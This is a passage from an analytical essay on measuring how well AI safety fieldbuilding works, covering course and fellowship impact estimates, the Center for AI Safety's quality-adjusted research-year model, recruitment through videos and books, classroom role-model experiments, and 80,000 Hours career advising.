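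But if the group is going to run anyway, paying for the adviser costs 2.5 years and adds three, so it is worth doing even though the adviser's Shapley share is only two. Leave-one-out credit gives the right answer when one funder makes one decision and everyone else's plans are settled. Shapley shares are better for adding up the achievements of several programmes, or when several funders are deciding together. Sempere (2019) prefers Shapley shares more generally in *Shapley values*, but admits to an enthusiasm "on the verge of partisanship".

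Neither method is easy to apply to a real career. A proper Shapley calculation requires Nanda's chance of becoming a researcher under each of the 64 possible combinations of his six influences, only one of which happened. If all six were necessary, each gets credit for a sixth of a career, or a seventh if Nanda gets a share too.

In practice, people split credit by rules of thumb. When a respondent in 2020 named coaching from 80,000 Hours, Open Philanthropy gave half the credit to the organisation and half to the coach. On the list of 34 influences, it gave one point for "slightly helped", three for "helped" and ten for "helped a lot", and subtracted the same points for hindrance. Such rules prevent double counting among the listed influences, but they don't estimate what would have happened without any of those influences.

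### A hundred careers from seven staff

80,000 Hours tries to estimate how many people BlueDot's courses added to AI safety. It reasons that if the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in AI safety jobs around 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot was in effect responsible for nearly 100 careers. BlueDot had a team of seven, so that is about fourteen careers per staff member.

The phrase "10% more likely" could mean several things. If the course raised each person's chance of joining by a tenth, for example from 50% to 55%, then one in eleven of the 1,000 who joined did so because of it, which gives 91 careers. If it added ten percentage points to the chance of each of the 7,000 people BlueDot had reached, it produced 700 careers. 80,000 Hours evidently means that about a tenth of the 1,000 would otherwise be doing something else.

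BlueDot could have had a much smaller effect and still been worthwhile. If its seven staff would otherwise have had seven research careers, they break even when 0.7% of the 1,000 alumni owe their research careers to the course. If the alumni are half as productive as the staff would have been, and stay half as long, the break-even share rises to 2.8%.

Seven is only the size of the team at one moment, though. The estimate should count all the years that BlueDot's staff have worked on the courses so far, including people who have since left. BlueDot Impact began as a set of reading groups in Cambridge in 2021 and now has a team of 20, according to its *About us*. Yearly staff numbers would give a better total, but a deliberately high guess is enough here. If 20 people had worked there throughout 2021 to 2026, they would have given up 120 years of direct work. A hundred recruits who each stay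 six years would add 600. On these figures the multiplier is 5, and BlueDot breaks even if 2% of the 1,000 owe their careers to it.

80,000 Hours mentions other omissions in a footnote, such as the course facilitators, the alumni who will find jobs later and those who will leave. It still considers 100 a reasonable approximation.

Nearly 1,000 alumni would be almost all of a field of 1,100, and assuming a larger field only partly removes the difficulty. BlueDot Impact says that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. If that means 3,000, its alumni would be a third of them. But BlueDot also says that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, and a quarter of 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, again most of the field.

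*Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) notes that BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates the percentage covers. The percentage may well include roles that a count of jobs at AI safety organisations would leave out. If a stricter count would include only 400 of the 1,000 alumni, and BlueDot caused 10% of those careers, it added 40. Its seven staff would break even at 1.75%, or seven careers, so BlueDot still looks like a good use of seven people.

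The course that BlueDot's founders ran in 2022 gives some idea of whether 10% is realistic. It admitted 342 people, 18 of whom already worked on AI safety. By early 2024, 123 of the 342 were working on it more or less full time. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had said in their applications that they hoped to enter the field. The other 20 had different plans or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not have entered without the course. If all 20 are credited to the course, it added 16% of the 123.

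The agreement with 10% is encouraging, but BlueDot was judging its own course. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and some of the 20 might have become interested in AI safety that winter without the course. But some of the 85 who already hoped to join might have given up without it.

### Turning careers into research

A hundred recruits could produce very different amounts of research, because some will go into policy or management, some will leave after two years, and some will be much better researchers than others. To account for this, Open Philanthropy weighted each respondent to its 2020 survey by the likely value of their career. Most weights were below 100, and a few were far higher. The weighting moved OpenAI up the rankings, because its employees tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

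In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that does research and fieldbuilding, published a more detailed method. Its unit is the quality-adjusted research year, or QARY. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as 2,000 hours of work on adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them), done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at the peak of their productivity. Work by other people, on other topics or at other times counts for more or less.

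The expected QARYs from one participant in a programme are:

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) × r(t) × p(t) × d(t) × k(t) dt, for t from 0 to 60 years

- s is the value of an hour of this kind of researcher's work relative to a research scientist's.
- a is the participant's ability relative to the average in machine learning.
- h(t) is the fraction of a full working year spent on research, t years after the programme begins.
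- r(t) is the relevance of the topic, with adversarial robustness set at 1.
- p(t) is productivity relative to the participant's own peak.
- d(t) is the weight given to research done t years from now.
- k(t) is the chance that the participant is still working in AI.

The integral adds up the weighted value of each moment over a whole career. To find the benefit of a programme, the Center for AI Safety calculates this total for each participant with and without the programme, then sums the differences. It then divides the result by the cost in millions of dollars.

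A research scientist has an s of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. A new PhD has an expected value of about 0.67, because some will become scientists or professors. Relevance is 100 for work on stopping AI systems from seeking power, 10 for research on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model), 1 for adversarial robustness, and zero for some machine learning research. An hour from a professor working on power-seeking therefore counts as much as 10,000 hours from an equally able PhD student working on adversarial robustness.

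The Center for AI Safety illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical programme that spends $100,000 on 100 average research scientists whose work is otherwise irrelevant to AI safety. After the programme, each scientist works for 60 years with an average relevance of 0.01. Every other factor stays at 1, so each scientist produces 60 × 0.01 = 0.6 QARYs and the programme produces 60, or 600 per million dollars. A relevance of 0.01 could mean that all 100 scientists spend 1% of their time on adversarial robustness, or that one switches to it completely and the other 99 carry on as before.

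In the full calculation, research done next year is worth 20% less than research done today. With that discount alone, the example's 60 QARYs fall to about 4.5, because the later decades of a career count for almost nothing. These are the published results for real and typical programmes, together with two ways of funding researchers directly:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
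| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Research workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize contest on detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One research scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
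| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The Atlas Fellowship gave selected school pupils a scholarship and a ten-day programme. The calculation ignores the fellowship's aims beyond AI safety research. The organisers were too busy to check the assumptions, so the Center for AI Safety leaned towards optimistic ones where it was unsure.

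### Half a research year for attending a party

On these numbers, spending a million dollars on conference socials would do about 170 times as much for AI safety as employing two scientists for a year. The socials cost only about $15 a head, and many of the guests are professors. But the result also depends on how much a social changes what its guests work on.

A reader who went through the published code worked out that the average relevance of a guest's research was assumed to rise from 0.206 to 0.257. This increase of about 25% comes to roughly half a QARY per guest, the equivalent of an extra six months of full-time research on adversarial robustness. The Center for AI Safety counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes as a guest. The reader found the figure surprising and asked where it had come from.

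For the trojan contest, the Center for AI Safety assumed that half of the entrants' research was already on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and that the other half had a relevance of 0.1, which gives an average of 5.05. The center then assumed that the contest moved 2% of their research towards trojans. Some of that research was already on trojans, so the average rose only to 5.15. Most of the long-term benefit comes from this increase of 0.1.

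The Center for AI Safety estimated these shifts without measuring them, by asking people who ran such programmes what they believed and adjusting the answers to make them consistent. It admits that this is "not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter", and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

The relevance scores are just as uncertain. The Center for AI Safety also imagined a prize for work on power-seeking, with a smaller award than the trojan contest. It estimated that the prize would produce 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the contest, mainly because the new topic had a relevance of 100 instead of 10. Two reasonable people could disagree about a topic's relevance by a factor of a thousand, and their estimates for a programme would then differ by the same factor.

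The ranking of the results is more reliable than their sizes. The social would still match the scientist if its effect were 1/170 of what was assumed, and the workshop would match the scientist at about 1/19. But quite possibly, most guests at a social don't change their research at all. A funder also can't spend a million dollars on socials, because the number of large conferences and willing guests is limited.

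### An unusually good scientist

The comparison with direct funding depends on who receives the money. One scientist working for one year produces 84 QARYs. For this figure, the Center for AI Safety assumes a scientist ten times as able as the average machine learning researcher, working on trojans, which have a relevance of 10. Multiplying ability by relevance gives 100, which discounting and slightly lower productivity reduce to 84. The students in the other programmes have roughly average ability (0.9 to 1.1), except for PhD students in the student group, who are at about 1.5.

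A funder who can only find average scientists should divide the 84 by ten, which gives about 17 QARYs per million dollars. The student group, at 140, then produces eight times as many QARYs per dollar as the scientist, instead of slightly fewer. The stipends produce twenty times as many as the scientist, and the summer course produces slightly more. The Atlas Fellowship still produces less than a third as many.

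One commenter looked for the tenfold ability in the published code, found every ability setting at one, and asked where the factor of ten was applied. Descriptions of the baseline also differ on the scientist's research topic, which is trojans in the two detailed evaluations but anomaly detection in the Center for AI Safety's introduction to them.

The two kinds of programme also differ in what their costs include. The $500,000 pays for the scientist's work, but the $5,200 for a social pays only for the event, and the guests' universities and employers pay for the research that follows. The social's lower cost is an advantage if those employers would pay the guests anyway, but it is misleading if the same funder will have to pay the recruits' salaries later.

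BlueDot's figures show how much this can matter. Suppose that half of its 100 extra careers belong to scientists of average ability who start now, work for six years on topics as relevant as trojans, and would otherwise have done nothing useful for the field. At a discount of 20% a year, six years count as 3.3, so the 50 scientists produce about 1,650 QARYs. The other 50 recruits do no research, so they add no QARYs, however good their work on legislation is. Thomas-Walters puts BlueDot's fundraising at $35 million, though BlueDot now gives a total of $71 million, and both totals include unspent money. Dividing by $35 million gives 47 QARYs per million dollars, which is nearly three times the figure for an average scientist and less than a third of the figure for an exceptional one.

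If the funder must also pay the 50 recruits $500,000 a year each, the total cost rises by $150 million and the result falls to about 9. Recruiting then looks worse than hiring the average scientist, partly because much of the recruits' work comes later. But the funder may not be able to hire even average scientists. If money is plentiful and nobody suitable is applying, a recruit's salary may take little from other work in the field, because the money would otherwise have gone unspent.

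### Comparing participants with near misses

Nobody seems to have published a successor to the Center for AI Safety's calculation or tested its guesses against what participants did afterwards. A commenter asked whether the center still uses the calculation to choose programmes.

More follow-up data exists than in 2023, but most of it only counts where participants ended up. For example, in what it called a shallow retrospective, Kairos found that around 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after its programmes. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes that train people for the field. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

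MATS publishes more data on its effects than most programmes. In one of its surveys, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But the survey's response rate was 46%, according to Thomas-Walters, and 30% of alumni said that they would have taken part without a stipend, so they might have gone into research anyway. Even when a programme changes someone's career, the field gains little if an equally good runner-up would have taken the job. Hardly anyone has asked employers whether such a runner-up existed.

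Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants whom a programme narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, a method called regression discontinuity design. Most programmes score applicants and accept those above a cutoff. People just above and just below it should be very similar, so a difference in what they are doing eighteen months later is probably due to the programme. The programmes already have the scores, and much of the other data needed is on LinkedIn, but they would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way.

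Small differences in score seem to mean little. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who looked back at early ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. Of the two who later performed best, one had been rated "somewhat above average" and the other "below average".

The main obstacle is sample size. A study needs nearly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50% and 40% going on to work in AI safety. Thomas-Walters gives cohort sizes of 60 for MATS, 30 for the training programme ARENA and 12 to 16 for LASR Labs, and only some of those people are near the admission cutoff. Several programmes would have to combine their data.

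The design also leaves out the strongest applicants, because no near miss is comparable to them. A commenter who works with the training programme ML4Good said that it runs mostly for its three best participants, who may have more impact than the other twelve combined. In reply to a similar comment from someone else, Thomas-Walters argued that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. A funder can use a study of near misses to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist.

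Ryan Kidd of MATS objected that his programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, though he said many of its alumni would not have been hired without it. He said Coefficient Giving has investigated the programme's effects in detail but hasn't published the results. Thomas-Walters replied that speed should be easier to measure, because the time each applicant takes to get a first job is on record.

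Bringing people into a field sooner can add a lot of research. If BlueDot's only effect had been to bring each of its 1,000 alumni into the field six months early, it would have added 500 years of work, provided that they didn't also leave six months earlier. That is nearly as much as 100 extra people would add if they each stayed for six years.

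## Books, videos and talks as recruiters

Most claims about books and videos as recruiters rest on audience counts or on the memories of people who joined. An evaluator can in principle find out what became of a fellowship's applicants, because the fellowship keeps a list of them, but for a popular book there is little more than sales figures and a few letters from readers. The best experiments tested short talks to school and university classes rather than books or videos.

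### From nine million views to a few researchers

In 2025, 80,000 Hours launched AI in Context, a YouTube channel of documentary-style videos about advanced AI. Its first long video, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, retold the *AI 2027* scenario. It had 8.9 million views by December 2025 and, according to Koehler (2026), more than ten million by May 2026.

Suppose one view in a thousand leads somebody to look for a course or a reading group, one in twenty of these people continues long enough to apply for research jobs, and one in twenty applicants gets one. The 8.9 million views would then lead to 8,900 searches, 445 applicants and 22 researchers. These proportions are made up, but any realistic ones would also turn a very large audience into very few recruits. The later stages depend on other people's courses, advisers and mentors. If every fellowship is already full, a video that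 doubles the number of applicants may only let the organisers be choosier.

The video may need to produce very few recruits to justify its cost of about $160,000, which includes roughly 450 hours of staff time. The Center for AI Safety puts the cost of a research scientist at $500,000 a year, so that money would pay for about four months of research. If a recruit is half as productive as such a scientist and stays for six years, the video breaks even if it produces a ninth of a recruit, or one recruit for every 83 million views.

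Nobody can tell whether the video worked, because any researchers it produced would be a tiny fraction of its viewers. If it did produce 22 researchers, that is one per 400,000 views, so a survey of 10,000 viewers probably wouldn't find any of them.

Few popular works reach an audience this large. The AI in Context team had expected its first video to get 15,000 to 50,000 views. Its second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, cost slightly more but by December had less than a third of the first video's views. Writers' influence is just as uneven. In Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, respondents named Eliezer Yudkowsky's work almost as often as all the effective altruism conferences combined.

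An aspiring populariser should expect to recruit nobody. In a hypothetical group of a hundred people who each spend a year writing a book or making videos, one brings 150 researchers into the field, nine bring in five each, and the other ninety bring in none. The average is almost two recruits. If each recruit is worth three years of the populariser's own research, the average year of popularising adds the equivalent of nearly six years of research. But one person accounts for more than three-quarters of that total. These are good odds for a funder who can back all hundred, but someone with only one career may want a sign of unusual talent before giving up research.

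A popular work finds an audience or doesn't within weeks, long before it brings in any recruits. A researcher can therefore write a few articles or make a cheap video and then decide whether to continue. A large audience doesn't prove success, though, because a popular work can make a field look ridiculous to the people the field needs.

### What an hour in a classroom can change

At Southern Methodist University in Dallas, women made up nearly half of the introductory economics classes but earned less than a quarter of the economics degrees. Porter and Serra (2020), in *Gender Differences in the Choice of Major*, tried to change this with two short talks. They asked two women studying economics there to choose the speakers from the university's graduates, and the students picked two charismatic women with interesting jobs. One worked for a fast-growing sweet retailer and had worked for a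 charity in Nicaragua and a toy company in Honduras. The other was a marketing director at a communications company.

In spring 2016 both speakers visited four introductory classes, which Porter and Serra had picked at random from the ten. Each speaker spent about 15 minutes per class describing her career and how economics had helped it. The talks raised the share of women who went on to major in economics by 8 percentage points, from about 9%, and had no effect on men. The four classes had about 130 women, so two hours of talks led to roughly ten more economics majors.

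Other recruiters may not do as well. The speakers visited only four classes, too few for chance to even out differences from the rest, and those four had fewer women, more first-year students and slightly lower grades. Porter and Serra allowed for this by comparing each class with the same class a year earlier, before any visits. Students had also chosen the two speakers as the best of 18 shortlisted graduates, and a field that sends whoever is free will probably get weaker results.

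*How Effective are Female Role Models in Steering Girls towards STEM?* (Breda, Grenet and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger trial in and around Paris. The foundation of the cosmetics company L'Oréal sent 56 women scientists into 98 high schools during the 2015–16 school year. In hour-long visits, the scientists showed slides and two short videos about stereotypes, then talked about their own work and answered questions.

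Breda and colleagues chose at random which half of the participating classes got a visit. They then used official records to find out what the 19,451 pupils were studying a year later, so nobody had to remember what had influenced them. These are the results for girls in their final year of school who were already specialising in science:

| What they studied the next year | Without a visit | Change due to a visit |
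|---|---|---|
| Any STEM subject | 28.9% | +2.0 points (may be chance) |
| A selective STEM course | 11.0% | +3.1 points |
| A male-dominated STEM subject, such as physics or computer science | 16.6% | +3.4 points |
| A selective STEM course, among girls in the top half at maths | 19% | +6.5 points |

The visits changed the plans of about one girl for every two final-year classes. Each scientist gave about five talks, mostly to classes two years younger, where the talks had no detectable effect on pupils' choices. On average, each scientist therefore changed the plans of slightly less than one girl. The 3.1-point estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 5 points.

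Some of the girls who switched would otherwise have studied biology or earth science, which helps explain why the increase for STEM as a whole was so small. Recruiters for a neglected field face the same problem, since a student who leaves climate science for AI safety is a loss to climate science.

The talks improved pupils' opinion of scientific jobs, and final-year girls became more likely to imagine having one, but pupils didn't like science more or do better in exams. Some visitors had extra slides about pay and employment, but their talks had no detectably larger effect on what girls went on to study. Porter and Serra also doubted that new information explained their result, and suggested that the speakers had inspired the students.

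The effect seems to have depended heavily on who spoke. Scientists employed by L'Oréal raised girls' enrolment in selective STEM courses by 5.4 percentage points, while doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers had no discernible effect. Breda and colleagues note that the company scientists had permanent, better-paid jobs, which may have looked more attractive. The company scientists had also volunteered, whereas the young researchers took part as a condition of their fellowships, and neither group was randomly assigned to schools. Still, the result gives fields a reason to question the assumption that their own researchers are their best recruiters.

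One message backfired: after the visitors told pupils that few women work in science, more pupils agreed that women don't really like science. Among final-year girls, the share rose from about 7% to 12%. The pupils may have been looking for a reason why there were so few women. A populariser who says that hardly anyone works on a problem could similarly lead listeners to conclude that there is a good reason to avoid it.

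Both trials show that an hour or less can change what some well-prepared young people study. But the speakers addressed pupils and students who were already in class, while viewers choose a video and can leave at any moment. The trials also measured what people enrolled in, not whether they went on to research careers. And the girls in Paris had well-known courses to apply to, while a student who finishes a book about a field of thirty people may not know where to go next.

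Longer exposure can also shape careers. The economist Alex Bell and colleagues linked the patents of 1.2 million American inventors to tax records, which showed where some of them had grown up. Children whose families moved to an area with many inventors were more likely to become inventors if they moved young, and they tended to invent in the technologies common there. Girls were more likely to take up a technology if local women held patents in it, but local men's patents made no such difference. Better schools can't easily explain such a specific pattern. However, a child who grows up among inventors gets an example to follow, contacts, advice and perhaps a first job, and a book offers only some of these.

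### Schrödinger's readers

The best-known example of a book that drew scientists into a young field is *What Is Life?*, which the physicist Erwin Schrödinger published in 1944. He asked how physics and chemistry could explain heredity, and suggested that genes carry a code in the structure of a molecule. James Watson read it as a student and turned from birds to genes. Francis Crick and Maurice Wilkins, physicists who had done wartime military research, also said it influenced their move into biology. The three shared a Nobel Prize in 1962 for their work on the structure of DNA.

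If the book did bring in even one of them, it may have done more for biology than most research careers. It didn't have to be original to do this. The biologist Max Perutz complained decades later that the book's true claims were already known and that most of its new ones were wrong.

But Watson, Crick and Wilkins might have entered molecular biology without Schrödinger's *What Is Life?*. Schrödinger took much of his account of the gene from Max Delbrück, a physicist who had moved into biology in the 1930s, before the book was written. By 1944 Delbrück and the biologist Salvador Luria were already building a group around the genetics of viruses that infect bacteria, and Watson later took his doctorate with Luria. The war had also left many physicists looking for a new subject, and Crick and Wilkins, both physicists, might have found biology through a colleague or a lecture.

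People's memories can greatly overstate a book's influence. Suppose 1,000 young physicists read the book and 1,000 equally curious ones don't, and that twenty of the readers and fifteen of the others become molecular biologists. All twenty readers may sincerely say that the book led them into the field, but it added only five people. A historian who interviews only molecular biologists will miss the 980 readers who stayed in physics, just as Coefficient Giving's surveys mostly missed people who never entered AI safety. MATS (2026) similarly warned that its voluntary alumni survey heavily overrepresented successful and engaged people.

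People who already feel drawn to a subject are more likely to pick up a book about it, so readers would join the field at a higher rate than non-readers even if the book had no effect. Those who join may also credit a famous book over a well-timed vacancy because it makes a better story. Some people read the book only after choosing the field and may later misremember the order.

People can also overlook part of a book's effect when they recall what influenced them. Ruth, the invented mathematics student, joined a reading group because she mentioned a book to a classmate. If another classmate had overheard and joined too, that person might credit the group without thinking of the book.

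### Minutes of attention per dollar

With so little known about recruits, a funder might settle for measuring attention. Marcus Abramovitch's *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which he published in 2025 with Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund, proposed a common unit for video channels. It is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar:

Score = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

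- Length is the running time of the video in minutes, and the share watched is the fraction that an average viewer sees.
- Qa is the quality of the audience. A random person counts as 1, and people with more influence or talent, or at a turning point in their careers, count for more.
- Qf is fidelity, or how well the video gets an important message across. The average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, counts as 1.
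- Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator most wants people to hear, from −1 to 1.
- Cost includes the market value of unpaid work.

Abramovitch collected the views and lengths of the videos on Miles's own channel and assumed that viewers watch a third of each video, which gave 31.6 million minutes. Miles had received about $300,000 in grants over three years, so Abramovitch guessed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million over ten years. The result was 31.6 minutes per dollar before any weighting. Abramovitch gave the audience a weight of 12 and the other two factors a weight of 1 each, which raised the score to about 379.

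For comparison, a dollar would buy 10 minutes of viewing by someone paid the average world income to watch, or about 8 minutes of YouTube advertising. Before weighting, Miles gets roughly three to four times as much attention per dollar as these crude alternatives. The rest of the lead comes from the audience weight. With the audience weight of 4 that Abramovitch gave Rational Animations, a channel of animated explainers, Miles's score would be 126, below the 150 to 300 that Abramovitch considered typical of good channels.

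The figure of 12 rests on about fifty informal conversations in which Abramovitch asked people which AI safety YouTubers they watched. All of them named Miles first. Abramovitch met around 46 of them at social events and at Mox, a venue in San Francisco, and messaged another four who worked in AI safety. Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips as The Inside View, objected that Miles came to mind first because he had been making AI safety videos the longest. Trazzi also pointed out that even if talented people tend to have watched Miles, most of his viewers may not be talented.

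Abramovitch replied that Miles found much of his audience through Computerphile, a computing channel popular with young people who enjoy technical puzzles. He added that trading firms pay heavily to advertise on small mathematics channels, so audiences must differ a lot in value. This is a good reason to weight audiences, but it doesn't justify a weight of 12 for Miles's.

Trazzi also disputed his score, in a comment under the forum version of *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*. The article gave his TikTok clips a score of 18, which he recalculated as 389. Both numbers appear to be viewing minutes per dollar, without the quality weights. Abramovitch's estimate of the viewing time, based on the number of views, was too low by a factor of about ten. For the cost, Trazzi counted the four weeks he had worked on a grant, at $2,000 a week, while Abramovitch counted all thirteen weeks since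 the first clip, paid or unpaid.

Abramovitch's approach to cost seems fairer, since a creator could otherwise look efficient by working for nothing. At $2,000 a week for thirteen weeks, and with Trazzi's corrected total of 4.15 million minutes, the clips come to 160 minutes per dollar. That is nearly nine times the original figure and less than half of Trazzi's.

People who agree on the minutes and the costs can still reach scores that differ tenfold, because they choose different quality weights. Abramovitch gave the clips an overall weight of 0.1, for a final score of 16. Trazzi's weight was about 1, which leaves the score at 160. Trazzi had first rated the fidelity of the clips at 0.9, but halved it after another commenter said that most TikTok viewers are idly scrolling. Abramovitch expected disagreement over the weights and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and put in their own.

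### Minutes, emails and careers

A bigger problem is that nobody wants viewing time for its own sake. The commenter Michael Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts because of a one-minute clip, while a book that takes a thousand minutes to read can change a life. Both may be right, since a few hours might matter more per minute than either a short clip or the tenth podcast by the same host.

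In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, Trazzi proposed counting the actions viewers take. In May 2025, a small channel called Siliconversations made a video urging viewers to email their political representatives about AI. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. Rational Animations made a video with ControlAI, the campaign group behind the emailing tool, and got 1.4 million views. Trazzi understood from people at both organisations that this video had led to many fewer emails. He thought the small channel did better because its whole video was about emailing representatives.

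Emails are a more useful measure for a policy advocate than for a recruiter, though, because sending one takes seconds and changing careers takes years. By this measure, a video that produces 2,000 emails and no researchers beats one that produces 100 emails and five researchers. Trazzi also saw this problem, and suggested comparing videos only with others that have a similar purpose, such as introducing the subject or keeping people in the field informed.

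Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels, so a fifth video about *AI 2027* may mostly reach people who have already seen the other four. He would give extra credit to original work such as *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute short film. It has had 500,000 views, and he believes it cost less than $20,000. If viewers watched a third of it on average, it produced at least 225 minutes of viewing per dollar before weighting, seven times Miles's figure.

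Abramovitch acknowledges that his scores are averages over a channel's whole life, but a funder needs to know what the next dollar will add. A channel's early videos may have reached the most receptive viewers, in which case its average would overstate the value of further funding. A new channel may have spent most of its money on learning and be about to improve.

The AI in Context team, which makes videos for 80,000 Hours, estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's careers website. Viewers are less likely than readers to be people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention. But most viewers would never have found the website, so a larger share of any effect on them is due to the video.

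The first video cost about 11 cents per hour watched and the second about 39 cents. Viewing equivalent to one hour on the website cost between 33 cents and $33 for the first video, and between $1.17 and $117 for the second. The team says even the most pessimistic estimate compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. That may be true, but a hundredfold range is too wide to help a funder choose between a video and a career adviser. The team also admits that it lacks good data on who watches the videos and whether they act differently afterwards.

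There is still no 2026 figure for how many viewers have entered the field. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the second video had passed three million views and that the video team had doubled its staff. By contrast, 80,000 Hours surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and learned of about 181 new placements. Employers can often tell where an application came from, but not whether the applicant saw a video two years earlier. Visits to the website fell in 2025, which 80,000 Hours attributed mainly to less marketing, and the videos evidently didn't send enough people there to make up for the fall.

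Funders are still backing videos despite the lack of data. Petr Lebedev, who makes science videos, lists on his Manifund page $120,000 from BlueDot for three videos promoting its courses. 80,000 Hours has released a third video, based on a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that sets out the whole argument that AI could be catastrophic.

The nearest thing to a count of recruits is a remark by Abramovitch that three of the people he spoke to said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos, though in his article he says more cautiously that the videos were at least part of the reason. If each of the three careers is worth three years of an average scientist's research, and the videos deserve a quarter of the credit, they added 2.25 years, slightly more than the two years of research that $1 million would buy. Abramovitch surely didn't meet every recruit, so the channel has probably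 repaid its cost. But if all three would have found the field anyway, their careers are no evidence that the videos added any research.

An experiment could give a better answer. BlueDot could advertise a video in twenty university towns, picked at random from a list of forty, and compare course applications from those towns with applications from the other twenty. Most applicants will never become researchers, but applicants far outnumber researchers, so a difference in applications would be easier to detect.

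## Career advice, courses and fellowships

Most people who become interested in a neglected field never work in it. Some lose interest, but others don't know how to join, or try and fail. Career advisers, courses, fellowships and small grants help these people at different points.

### From interest to a job

In 2016 Zac Kenton was doing a PhD in theoretical physics and expected to become an academic. He came across effective altruism in 80,000 Hours' career guide and decided to switch to AI safety. After his PhD he worked as a data scientist and had a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser, who introduced him to several AI safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, according to notes to 80,000 Hours' review of that year. He later became a research scientist at DeepMind.

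Kenton was good at mathematics and had a salary, so contacts and a plan may have been most of what he needed. An adviser can supply both in an hour, and can also correct mistaken beliefs, such as some people's belief that they are unsuited to a field because two employers turned them down. Answering questions online in 2023, 80,000 Hours' advisers suggested that applicants conclude little until ten employers have rejected them without an interview, though they called the number somewhat arbitrary.

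An hour of career advice is too short to teach someone a subject. A course takes weeks and gives people knowledge and a group of peers, but someone who finishes it can't yet show an employer that they can do research. A fellowship provides a mentor, who can later write a reference, and a piece of work that employers can judge for themselves.

Even a fellowship may not give candidates everything employers need. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what they needed from candidates. It recommended that mentors assess fellows in a standard way, that policy fellows work inside policy organisations, and that technical fellows get access to production codebases, the large shared programs that run companies' products. It also concluded that AI automation is raising the standard newcomers must meet.

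Small grants help people who couldn't otherwise afford to spend six months studying and applying for jobs. Marius Hobbhahn's personal grant worked this way. But a grant does little for someone who mainly lacks a mentor, and may only pay for six months of reading alone. An adviser who knows the applicant can sometimes tell whether they mainly need money or a mentor, and 80,000 Hours' advisers have begun to make small grants themselves.

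### How 80,000 Hours advises people

80,000 Hours has given free one-to-one advice to more than 5,000 people. It asks applicants which problems they find most pressing and which careers they are considering. According to *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, 80,000 Hours wants to advise people who make social impact one of their main career goals, think about it analytically and already know the basic ideas in its career guide. They would also have the potential to excel in a demanding career and hope to work on the problems that 80,000 Hours ranks highest, especially risks from AI.

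80,000 Hours uses an AI system for the first review of applications, with criteria it developed from more than 20,000 applications reviewed by hand. If the organisation is highly confident that staff would make the same decision as the system, it may act on that decision without human review. Applicants can ask for a second review.

Successful applicants provide more information and then have a video call with an adviser. The adviser goes through their options, suggests next steps such as particular jobs, and may introduce them to experts or hiring managers. In 2023 one adviser estimated that advisers spent 2.25 hours on each person, including preparation, notes and later emails, and that a full-time adviser held about 400 calls a year.

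| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
| Calls | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Average usefulness rating, out of 7 | 5.91 | 5.98 | 5.88 | 5.91 | 6.03 |

These figures come from the review 80,000 Hours published in 2025, which covers 2023 to mid-2025. The organisation said that raising its bar for accepting applicants had cut the number of calls by about 20%. The bar is even higher for people who aren't mainly interested in AI, although advisers still speak to some who want to work on other problems, such as animal welfare. Advisers have also started approaching talented people who could contribute to AI safety soon, instead of waiting for them to apply.

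The service has grown little since then. 80,000 Hours had four advisers at the start of 2026 and planned about 300 calls for the first quarter, a slightly slower pace than in 2024. It had also released a test version of AdvisorBot, a chatbot that helps people prepare for calls and look for jobs. In May it advertised for up to three more advisers, each of whom would hold 10 to 12 calls a week.

### Counting changed careers

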